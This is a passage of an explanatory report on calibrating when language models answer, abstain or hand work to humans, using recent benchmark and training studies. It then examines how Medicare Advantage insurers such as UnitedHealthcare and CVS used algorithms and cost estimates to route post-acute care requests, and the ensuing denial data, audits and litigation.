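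Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, did much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy given in the hint, convert it to an error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. With a hint of 70% and a ratio of 4, the result is 0.30 × 4 = 1.2, which is above 1, so the model should escalate. The training covered three of the four datasets and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model made the right choice at least 98.3% of the time on every dataset and wording, including the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

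This success depends on the hint. Without it, accuracy on the hotel and loan cases fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% overstates how well the model did, because it averages over all the cost ratios. At a ratio of 2 or 50, the threshold is so low or so high that a made-up figure of 80% leads to the right choice for almost any true accuracy. At a ratio of 4, the true figure matters, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught it to apply a threshold to a number that someone else supplies, and an insurer has no such number for a new claim unless it builds a way to estimate one.

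### Why tests reward guessing

Part of the problem comes from how developers test and train models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and argue that it helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. They asked one model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

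Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 8 right and 32 wrong, and scores 68. A leaderboard ranks the second model higher, and a developer who picks training methods by leaderboard score will keep whatever made it guess. A containment target gives a customer service team a similar incentive to favor answering over escalating. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reasonably notes that tests do not directly cause false answers, though they set the wrong incentives.

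An early experiment provides direct evidence that the scoring used in training matters. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the responses that earn the most reward. Some versions got a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, while others also lost points for mistakes. The researchers then scored both kinds on a scale that penalises errors and gives zero for always abstaining. On trivia questions, the versions trained without a penalty scored −0.133 and those trained with one scored +0.034. On a second set of questions, the scores were −0.347 and −0.037, respectively.

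Kalai and colleagues propose changing the tests. Each question would state a confidence threshold t, and the instructions would explain that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and the expected score is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.) In the example above, the guessing model would now score 68 − 96 = −28, while the one that abstained would keep its 60.

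This scoring applies the cost rule to an exam. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining, which is the equivalent of a referral, loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) makes the link to Chow's rule explicit. It also proves that, for yes-or-no questions whose answers follow a fixed rule, abstaining cuts a learner's worst-case loss by at most a factor of two at a threshold of 0.75 and a factor of five at 0.9. The reduction is much smaller for some kinds of rule.

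Many older tests penalised wrong answers without disclosing how heavily. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because a hidden penalty leaves each developer to guess the trade-off. With a stated threshold, a single model can be the best at every threshold. They also want the change made to the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because developers can ignore a separate test for false answers. They accept that the penalty would ideally match the real harm of an error, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the application and the users.

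### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The remedy works only if models can act on the threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried it on four frontier models in the April 2026 version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that these models abstained more as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that never answers.

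Moon then ran a more detailed test on smaller models. He took 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked them short factual questions. On 500 of the questions he varied the stated threshold and whether the prompt contained an extra line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
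|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line greatly changed the models' behaviour, but changing the threshold had hardly any effect. Without the line, the models even abstained slightly less at the strictest threshold. Adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75, but the models abstained just as much at 0.5, so testing only at 0.75 would wrongly suggest that they had started obeying the threshold.

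Moon also checked each question for consistency. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 has no reason to answer it at 0.9. Without the extra line, an average of 13.5% of questions were inconsistent in this way, and for one version 40% were. The stated threshold might have changed a model's estimate of its accuracy, which would explain some of these reversals. Abstention cannot rise much from 93%, but four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and their abstention rates changed by no more than 3.4 points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

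Moon tested whether the models could apply the rule without having to estimate their own accuracy, by showing them one of their own answers, telling them the probability that it was correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a measure where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following the rule exactly scores 1. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when those two had to judge their own answers without being told the probability, their abstention rates changed by only about three points.

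These results come mostly from small models that answer in one step, and may not apply to stronger ones. Moon cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which frontier models chose better when they were given the decision on its own, or when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps. This is consistent with the gains DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got from combining stated costs with reasoning. However, size alone does not solve the problem. Moon also cites Kumaran and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer whenever its confidence was above 10%.

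### Better choices or better answers?

Developers can also train a model to abstain, and trained models usually make fewer errors. That improvement could come from choosing better when to abstain or from knowing more answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two. Any model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions, so they compared methods at matched coverage, with each method answering the same share of questions.

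They mainly studied TruthRL, a method that gives a model a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They compared it with the same starting model plus an outside filter that withholds the least certain answers. One filter used the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. A stronger one used semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions.

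Two averages from these nine pairings explain most of the result. Of the questions it withheld, the simple filter was right to withhold 59.5%, in the sense that the original answer was wrong. The figure was 84.6% for semantic entropy and 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL also corrected more answers than it spoiled, by a net 5.1% of the questions it answered. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and each method must answer 700. At those average rates the results would be:

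| | Wrong answers withheld | Net answers corrected | Errors left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | 178 | 0 | 222 | 31.7% |
| Semantic entropy | 254 | 0 | 146 | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 253 | 35 | 112 | 16.0% |

Training taught the model when to abstain, but a good filter chooses at least as well without any training. The rest of training's advantage came from better answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried training a model only for accuracy and adding a filter afterwards. With a filter based on the model's internal activity, this combination had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. The advantage came from the one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, while the combination did slightly worse than TruthRL on the other two models.

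### What reinforcement learning does with the penalty

Zhang and colleagues found that raising the reward for abstaining usually had little effect on how often their models answered. Under TruthRL's scheme, a model that earns a reward of *a* for abstaining should answer only when its chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. They retrained their models with *a* at −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which should have raised the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 to 0.75. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7%. In eight of the nine comparisons, the share of questions answered changed by less than five percentage points across the whole range of *a*.

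One possible explanation is how this kind of training computes its signal. Terven and colleagues gave 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the remedy's scoring on a different scale. The model produced eight responses to each question, and the training compared each response's reward with the average of the other seven. Suppose none of the eight abstains, and four are right and four wrong. At t = 0.6, a correct answer earns 0.4 and the others average −0.17, a difference of 0.57. At t = 0.9, it earns 0.1 and the others average −0.47, which is the same difference. When no response abstains, t cancels out, so the model learns nothing about the penalty.

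The penalty has an effect only when the group contains both answers and abstentions. In a group of eight with four right answers, three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention scores 0.03 above the average answer at t = 0.6 and 0.33 above it at t = 0.9. A model that rarely abstains at the start therefore gets few chances to learn the value of abstaining.

In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues trained some versions of Qwen3-14B with a reward that followed the threshold in the prompt. For the others, the prompts were the same but the reward always used a threshold of 0.75. When the researchers raised the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by 2.0 points in the first group and by 2.2 in the second. The first group scored higher overall, but with only three training runs per group, the difference could have been chance. These results don't prove that reinforcement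 learning can't teach a model to adjust to a stated threshold, and each run used only 504 questions.

Training on worked examples has a related weakness. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. When he trained another version on four thresholds, the share of questions it answered fell as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, which any user could do, raised the share at 0.75 to 93%. The failure isn't universal, since the same training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at a threshold it had not seen, though Moon ran that test only once.

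### Asking for help during a task

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, so it can also escalate halfway. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when it should. Let B be the agent's current estimate that it will succeed, q the chance that the helper succeeds, g the cost of handing over, w the cost of a wrong result, k the cost of each further step and n the number of steps left. Finishing alone costs n × k + (1 − B) × w, and handing over costs g + (1 − q) × w. Handing over is cheaper when

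B < q − g/w + n × k/w.

At the last step, this is the threshold for escalating to a reviewer who sometimes errs. The threshold is higher at earlier steps because an agent that is likely to fail would waste the steps that remain.

This comparison omits the option of continuing for a while and deciding later with more evidence. Shaikh simulated 40-step tasks with a helper that was right 90% of the time, a penalty of 0.15 of an error for each handover, and a penalty of 0.002 for each step. The agent started with a 60% chance of success. Under the simple rule, it escalated 62% of tasks at the first step, and 93.4% of results were correct. Under the best rule, which used a threshold of only 0.02 to 0.08 during the task and 0.75 at the end, it escalated 40% of tasks, 96.0% of results were correct, and the total penalty was lower.

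An agent should wait before handing over only when each step costs little. When Shaikh made each step ten times as expensive, the best threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, so the agent should hand over almost at once. An agent whose steps can do harm, such as one that sends payments, is in a similar position and should ask before it acts.

The greatest danger is an agent that is confidently wrong. Shaikh disguised up to 30% of the failing tasks as successes while the agent worked on them. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate from 47% to 37%. He proves that the error in the agent's estimate limits the extra cost, and concludes that better calibration is worth more than a cleverer escalation rule. In a test with real models, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model handed tasks to one with 7 billion. Deciding whether to hand over a task while working on it beat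 deciding afterwards at equal cost. Both models were small, so the test doesn't show what happens when the helper is a person, whose time costs far more.

### Inside the model or outside it?

A few lines of ordinary code, rather than the model, can compare the threshold with a separate estimate of the answer's accuracy. Raising the threshold can then never increase coverage, and no sentence in the prompt can change the threshold.

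This approach did best in the direct comparison by Terven and colleagues. They left Qwen3-14B's answers unchanged and trained a second copy of the model to judge them. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own judgement, the trained judge raised coverage on trivia questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. It also scored higher than every version trained by reinforcement learning, although it was trained on more questions.

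An outside threshold depends on accurate probabilities, and these tend to become less accurate on a different set of questions. The judge that Terven and colleagues trained still scored below always abstaining on a second set. With Moon's outside threshold, models answered 46% of questions at 0.5 and 17% at 0.75, while models told to reply "I abstain" answered under 10% at either level. Moon had corrected the probabilities for this test using known answers to the same kind of question. When he corrected them on common trivia and applied them to a set that included many obscure facts, the result at 0.75 was worse than never answering. The correction needs few examples, at least on familiar kinds of questions. For OLMo 3 7B, 200 labelled questions were enough to beat always abstaining, but 100 were not.

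The best evidence for building the escalation decision into the model comes from Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They trained models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. Reinforcement learning on the model's weights gave the most accurate decisions. On mathematics it scored 0.84 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for separate probes and small add-on modules. The models also kept their ability to solve problems. With simpler training on labels alone, they often lost much of that ability, keeping on average a third of it in mathematics and a fifth in science.

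That is good evidence for training a model to judge its own limits, but not for building the threshold into it. Yang and colleagues had to fix a threshold before training. In mathematics, they counted a question as within the model's ability if at least one of five attempts was correct, which is far too lax for a system that gets a single attempt at an insurance claim. Changing that standard means relabelling the questions and training again. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models, each trained for one fixed penalty, beat an outside threshold when the penalty was high, so an organisation with a single, stable and very serious kind of error might still prefer a dedicated model.

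Most of this evidence is about small open models answering factual questions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested larger models, and Kalai and colleagues tested then-frontier models, but all of these are older than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may well follow a stated threshold more closely. The argument for keeping the threshold outside the model would still hold, because the costs that determine it differ between organisations and change over time. An operator can edit a number in code in a minute, and an auditor can read it.

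It is better to train the model to answer well and judge its own answers, and to have separate code compare those judgments with the threshold. The operator then needs correct answers for a sample of its own cases, including cases the system would have settled alone. The operator also has to repeat the correction for every new model. Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often weakened a model's own confidence signals, so an upgrade that improves the answers can still make the old threshold wrong.

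## What do health insurers' records show?

Companies that count each escalation as a failure tend to escalate too little. Health insurers under pressure to cut costs, by contrast, can have a reason to send more cases to people, because a reviewer who refuses an expensive treatment may save the insurer thousands of dollars, far more than the review costs.

The best evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, which is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays each insurer a set amount per member, however much care the member uses. Traditional Medicare mostly checks claims after treatment, but nearly all Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require the insurer's approval before some services, known as prior authorization. In 2022 these insurers received more than 46 million requests and refused 7.4% of them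 in whole or in part.

Most of the dispute concerns post-acute care, which patients receive after a hospital stay. Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and therapy, inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide more intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals treat people who remain critically ill. In 2022 an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. An insurer saves a lot by sending a patient home, and sometimes the patient does just as well there.

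The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) is the main source on how insurers sort these requests. Staff of the Democratic majority, led by Senator Richard Blumenthal, wrote it from more than 280,000 pages that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS provided, mostly covering 2019 to 2022. It is one party's account, and the staff chose which emails and slides to quote, but the denial figures come from the insurers, and the footnotes include many of their replies.

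### UnitedHealthcare's sorting model

In March 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee that oversees prior authorization heard a presentation on a model that "auto approved" some requests for medical procedures and "force pended" the others, setting them aside for a review team. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS all told the subcommittee that their automation could only approve requests, and that any medical denial had to come from a human. A request therefore had to be escalated before anyone could deny it on medical grounds.

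The model's weighted factors included the money UnitedHealthcare would save by approving a request automatically instead of paying people to review it, how often reviewers currently denied the service, and the service's potential for "Fraud, Waste and Abuse". The labour saving favours automation, while a high denial rate favours escalation. But a denial rate doesn't measure how often reviewers are right to refuse a service. If they refuse one too readily, a model that gives weight to the denial rate will send them more requests for it.

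By April, tests had shown that the model sped up reviews and increased denials. According to the minutes, reviewers had found evidence supporting denial of some requests that the original review had missed. The subcommittee's staff treat the increase as a warning sign, but denials would also increase if the model helped reviewers notice real problems. Distinguishing the two would require an independent check of the extra denials, and the staff cite none.

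In May, committee members worried about the cost of "increasing manual review rates" in the division that ran the Medicare Advantage plans. Cost concerns like this are the usual pressure to escalate less. They still approved the model provisionally, and agreed to consider later whether to change some rules "from auto decision to force pend", which would escalate more cases. The committee also approved a second tool, which pointed reviewers to the relevant parts of a patient's file and shortened each review by six to ten minutes. By making it less expensive to review more cases, this tool weakened the argument for automatic approval.

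UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for post-acute care rose steeply over the same period:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| **All post-acute care** | **8.7%** | **10.9%** | **16.3%** | **22.7%** |

The mix of requests hardly changed between 2019 and 2022, so it doesn't explain the rise. Multiplying the rates by the number of requests gives about 22,000 denials in 2019 and 74,500 in 2022. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so a regulator who saw just the overall figure would have missed the change.

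Whether automation caused the rise is much less clear. The staff's evidence is mainly that the two happened at the same time. They don't show that the sorting model ever handled requests for post-acute care, and they acknowledge that the minutes describe clinicians denying more requests while using it, not software issuing denials.

### What a denial was worth to CVS

In October 2022, CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in "administrative costs", mainly reviewers' time. It also estimated that 225,000 denials of such requests had saved $2.5 billion in "medical costs", the care it did not have to pay for. That comes to about $76 for each automated approval and $11,100 for each denial.

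If these averages held for every case, approving a request automatically would benefit CVS only if the chance that a reviewer would refuse it was below 76/11,100, or 0.7%. The escalation threshold would therefore be 99.3%. The real figure would vary with the treatment, and both estimates cover all of CVS's insurance business, not just Medicare Advantage. But the two estimates are so far apart that CVS could be wrong by a factor of ten and still want to review most requests with an appreciable chance of refusal.

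CVS's use of automation fits this arithmetic. The company projected that by the end of 2022 it would automatically approve 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for surgery and other procedures, but only 11% of requests concerning admission to a facility or length of stay.

The clearest example is a test that CVS presented in November 2019. It had trained a model on past requests for inpatient care to predict the probability of approval, and then ran the model on newer requests at two settings. These are the results for Medicare Advantage:

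| | "Maximize savings" | "Maximize auto-approvals" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mistake" rate | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Net result | gain of about $3.6 million | loss of over $400,000 |

A "mistake" was an automatic approval of a request that CVS's own staff thought should have been denied. The test covered nearly half a million requests, so the 0.6-point difference is just under 3,000 extra approvals. CVS put the cost of the extra care at more than $8 million, or about $2,700 per approval. The net result worsened by only about $4 million, so the second setting must have saved roughly another $4 million in reviewers' time. Each extra dollar saved on reviews added about two dollars in spending on care.

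At CVS's own prices, choosing "maximize savings" was a sound use of the cost rule. That setting approved a request automatically only when the labour saved exceeded the expected cost of approving wrongly. The other setting kept approving requests until total labour savings roughly equalled total extra spending, so its net result was close to zero. Choosing it would have been a mistake, because a threshold should be judged by the cases just above it rather than by its average result.

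The calculation included the cost of approving care that CVS thought it should have refused, but not the cost of refusing care that a patient needed. A wrongful denial could happen only after escalation, so leaving out that cost made escalation look safer than it was. CVS added to this bias by counting the model as wrong when it approved a request that met Medicare's rules but that a reviewer would have refused.

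Some of the approvals counted as mistakes in CVS's test were probably correct. In a 2022 study cited by the subcommittee's staff, the Inspector General of the US health department examined a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019 and found that 13% should have been approved. At that rate, about 390 of the 3,000 extra approvals in CVS's test would have been correct.

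### Two per cent for post-acute care

Under the "maximize savings" setting, CVS found a mistake rate of 0.5% for ordinary hospital admissions but 5.2% for post-acute care. A presentation the following month suggested automatically approving 12.2% of all Medicare Advantage inpatient requests, but only 2.0% of those for post-acute care, with the other 98% going to reviewers.

These figures describe a plan. CVS told the subcommittee that, during the years the staff examined, it used the models to gather and analyse data, not to decide admissions to facilities. It put the model into use in May 2023, and only for skilled nursing. CVS also said that it "continued to strive" to approve more requests automatically.

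According to other documents, in January 2019 CVS expected requests for procedures in the division that included Medicare Advantage to grow by 16% that year, while the team that reviewed them shrank from 242 people to 220. Without automation, each reviewer would have had about 28% more work. CVS proposed, among other solutions, a system that would approve easy requests automatically, so that reviewers could concentrate on those with a "significant" probability of denial. CVS said it introduced this system in August 2020 for a limited number of procedures.

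In January 2022 a senior employee listed the rate at which staff referred requests to doctors among the year's goals. The employee's manager replied only about "unnecessary" referrals, but linked the success of the process to how often the doctors denied the requests they received. The subcommittee's staff infer that this could put pressure on doctors to deny. If every approval makes a referral look unnecessary, the staff who refer requests could also learn to pass on likely denials, even though a difficult case that ends in approval may have needed a doctor just as much.

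Two months later, an agenda recorded that CVS had "de-prioritized" a plan to require fewer prior authorizations, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Between 2019 and 2022, the number of post-acute requests it subjected to prior authorization grew by 57.5%, while its membership grew by about 40%. Its denial rate stayed roughly level, at 24% to 26%, but its post-acute denials rose from about 36,000 to 61,000 a year. An insurer can therefore deny much more care by reviewing more requests, without its reviewers becoming stricter.

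### When cost pressure raises escalation

CVS's incentives fit a simple formula. Let d be the chance that a reviewer will refuse a request and m the money the insurer saves by refusing, with r still the cost of a review. The insurer gains from escalating when

r < d × m.

Pressure to save money makes an insurer give more weight to both the cost of a review (r) and the savings from a refusal (m), but in post-acute care m is usually far larger than r. With the CVS averages and a 5% chance of refusal, a $76 review saves an expected $555. A company that runs a customer service bot has no such incentive to escalate, because the staff who take over the bot's hard cases rarely save the company money by refusing something.

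An honest threshold would also count the patients whom reviewers refuse wrongly. Let e be the share of refusals that are wrong and h the harm each one causes. Only correct refusals avoid waste, since a wrong one merely keeps money that the insurer owed. Escalation is then worthwhile when

r + d × e × h < d × (1 − e) × m.

In the same example, if 13% of refusals are wrong, automatic approval is better than escalation only if each wrongful refusal does at least about $63,000 of harm. If half are wrong, about $8,000 is enough. Reviewing nearly every request for expensive care could therefore be right or badly wrong, depending on how often reviewers make mistakes. CVS's test left out both e and h.

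Insurers have a reasonable case for some review. For years, nursing homes made money by keeping patients as long as possible. A few studies, based mostly on data from 2018 or earlier, found that Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care without doing worse. Review can also catch false or inflated claims. These arguments support a positive m, but they don't justify leaving e out of the calculation.

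Humana's record suggests that denials can also rise without software. Its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022, after training sessions that stressed these hospitals' high cost and suggested ways to explain denials to doctors. The subcommittee's staff found no evidence of how far Humana automated these decisions, and they accept that its criteria followed common guidelines. Their comparison also starts in 2020, when Humana had suspended some reviews because of the pandemic, which makes the rise look larger. The 2022 rate was only about four points above the 2019 rate of 57.3%.

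### nH Predict and the one per cent target

Insurers also decide how long to keep paying once a patient has been admitted. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages post-acute care for several insurers and uses an algorithm, nH Predict, to estimate how long each patient will need it. According to Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, a case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The algorithm compares these with a database of six million earlier patients to predict a length of stay and a discharge date.

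In 2019, naviHealth's tool predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes recorded that she was in severe pain and could not dress herself. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her more than three weeks of treatment. naviHealth said it used the tool only to inform families and providers about the care a patient might need, not to make coverage decisions.

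Ross and Herman also obtained internal documents that set case managers a target of keeping the total length of their patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's projection in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Under the 2023 target, if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days between them. If one patient needed five extra days, the others would have to leave at least four days early in total.

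Case managers assembled the records, ran the algorithm, and either asked for more time or recommended a denial. A doctor made the final decision on denials. Three former case managers said that missing the target could get them disciplined or fired. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth had fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. Documents show that the target existed, but the claims about punishment come from a few former employees.

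UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors made these decisions according to Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to the care of individual patients.

The target is a useful check on the algorithm when applied to the whole company, but it mostly punishes bad luck when applied to each case manager. Suppose patients with a predicted stay of 17 days do need 17 on average, with a standard deviation of eight days. For a case manager with 27 patients, like one whom Ross and Herman observed, the total would exceed the projection by more than 1% about 46% of the time through chance alone. Even with 300 patients, this would happen more than a third of the time. Across hundreds of thousands of patients,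 chance would have almost no effect, so an excess of 1% would be a useful sign that the predictions were too low.

A close match wouldn't prove that the algorithm was accurate either. If patients leave because payment stops on the predicted day, the prediction will look correct whether or not they had recovered. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that past patients sometimes left because they could not afford to stay, so an algorithm trained on their stays also learns from their inability to pay. When Ross and Herman investigated, naviHealth had published no scientific study of nH Predict's performance in practice.

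The denial rates don't show whether nH Predict also influenced who was admitted. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 described a naviHealth coordinator using it to determine the best placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. In the lawsuit over nH Predict, UnitedHealth submitted evidence that naviHealth did not use the tool for rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. If that is correct, the tool does not explain about 40% of the extra denials between 2019 and 2022, which were for those two kinds of facility.

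### The Lokken lawsuit

The estate of Gene Lokken, a Medicare Advantage member, and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth in November 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of their insurance contracts. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and of good faith to continue. The central question is whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

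UnitedHealth denies that its nH Predict algorithm makes coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, did not resolve that dispute. It requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, and the performance reviews and pay of care coordinators and medical directors. The company does not have to disclose the algorithm's source code or the data behind it. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how UnitedHealth rewarded its employees but be unable to test the algorithm's predictions.

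The latest dispute is over what members' premiums paid for. In the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid because their premiums were meant to buy a review process that they did not get. On this theory, replacing human review causes members a loss whether or not a particular denial was right. UnitedHealth wanted to add the defence that courts cannot second-guess rates filed with a regulator, and the plaintiffs objected that it had raised this too late. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the magistrate judge let the company amend its answer on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

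UnitedHealth filed the new answer three days later. Georgetown Law's list of the main documents in the case ends with another scheduling order, dated 18 September 2026. The case had not reached trial, so the claim that nH Predict replaced doctors' decisions was still an allegation.

### What happens when patients appeal

In June 2026 the health department's Inspector General published two reports on requests that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers processed in June 2024. The reports are stronger evidence about denials than the Senate documents because they cover more companies and come from an official watchdog. But their main findings are about insurers and their contractors, and don't establish that algorithms caused any of the denials.

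The insurers refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of these refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed. Out of 1,000 requests, that means 120 refusals, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals, with about 98 refusals never appealed.

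The 95% covers only refusals that people appealed. The error rate for all refusals may be lower, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Some appeals may also succeed because the doctor sends better evidence. The subcommittee's staff suggest that an insurer may also reverse a refusal early to avoid losing before an independent reviewer, which can lower its public quality rating. But if a reversal means that the original decision was wrong, at least 17% of all refusals were wrong, and the share could be far higher because that figure assumes every refusal that nobody appealed was right.

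Appeals also show how little of the cost of a wrongful refusal the insurer may bear. If it reverses only 17% of refusals, it keeps the savings from the other 83%, including any that were wrong. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. The group said it aimed to make the correct decision early, which would help patients. But a system that predicts appeals would direct the most attention to people likely to complain, when patients too ill to appeal may need it more.

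naviHealth handled half of the skilled nursing requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves and 9% at other contractors. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals. The difference in refusal rates might partly reflect different patients, but the Inspector General questioned whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly.

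For rehabilitation and long-term acute care, the three largest insurers refused more requests than most of their competitors, as HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found. On appeal, the 19 insurers reversed 43% of rehabilitation refusals and 36% of those for long-term care. Setting the company figures reported by MedCity News (2026) beside the Senate data gives a rough trend in denial rates:

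| | 2019 | 2022 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation | 43.6% | 71.4% | 66% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term care | 53.7% | 83.7% | 71% |
| Humana, rehabilitation | 55.4% | 51.3% | 54% |
| Humana, long-term care | 57.3% | 61.4% | 72% |
| CVS, rehabilitation | 39.3% | 48.1% | 51% |
| CVS, long-term care | 61.7% | 72.5% | 80% |

The last column covers a single month, so small changes mean little. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare of 14 July 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued that the disparities found in 2024 had persisted or grown worse (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). The figures in the last column only partly support this. Humana's and CVS's rates rose, but UnitedHealthcare's fell for both kinds of facility. UnitedHealthcare's rate for skilled nursing was 12.9%, close to the 12.6% recorded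 in 2022, and the company reversed 99.7% of the skilled nursing refusals that patients appealed.

The senators also challenged the insurers' claims that they were reducing the burden of prior authorization. In 2023, UnitedHealthcare announced that it would remove the requirement for services that made up nearly 20% of its requests. According to the subcommittee's 2024 report, those changes did not include post-acute care. An insurer can therefore conduct far fewer reviews overall and still review the requests where a refusal saves the most money.

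The letter asked UnitedHealthcare to explain its denial rates, list the AI tools it used and confirm whether humans still made every final denial. It also asked how many reviewers the company had and how many were doctors, and set a deadline of 28 July. The rapid sign-offs reported at another insurer, Cigna, suggest that a human signature alone would not show that someone had properly reviewed a denial.

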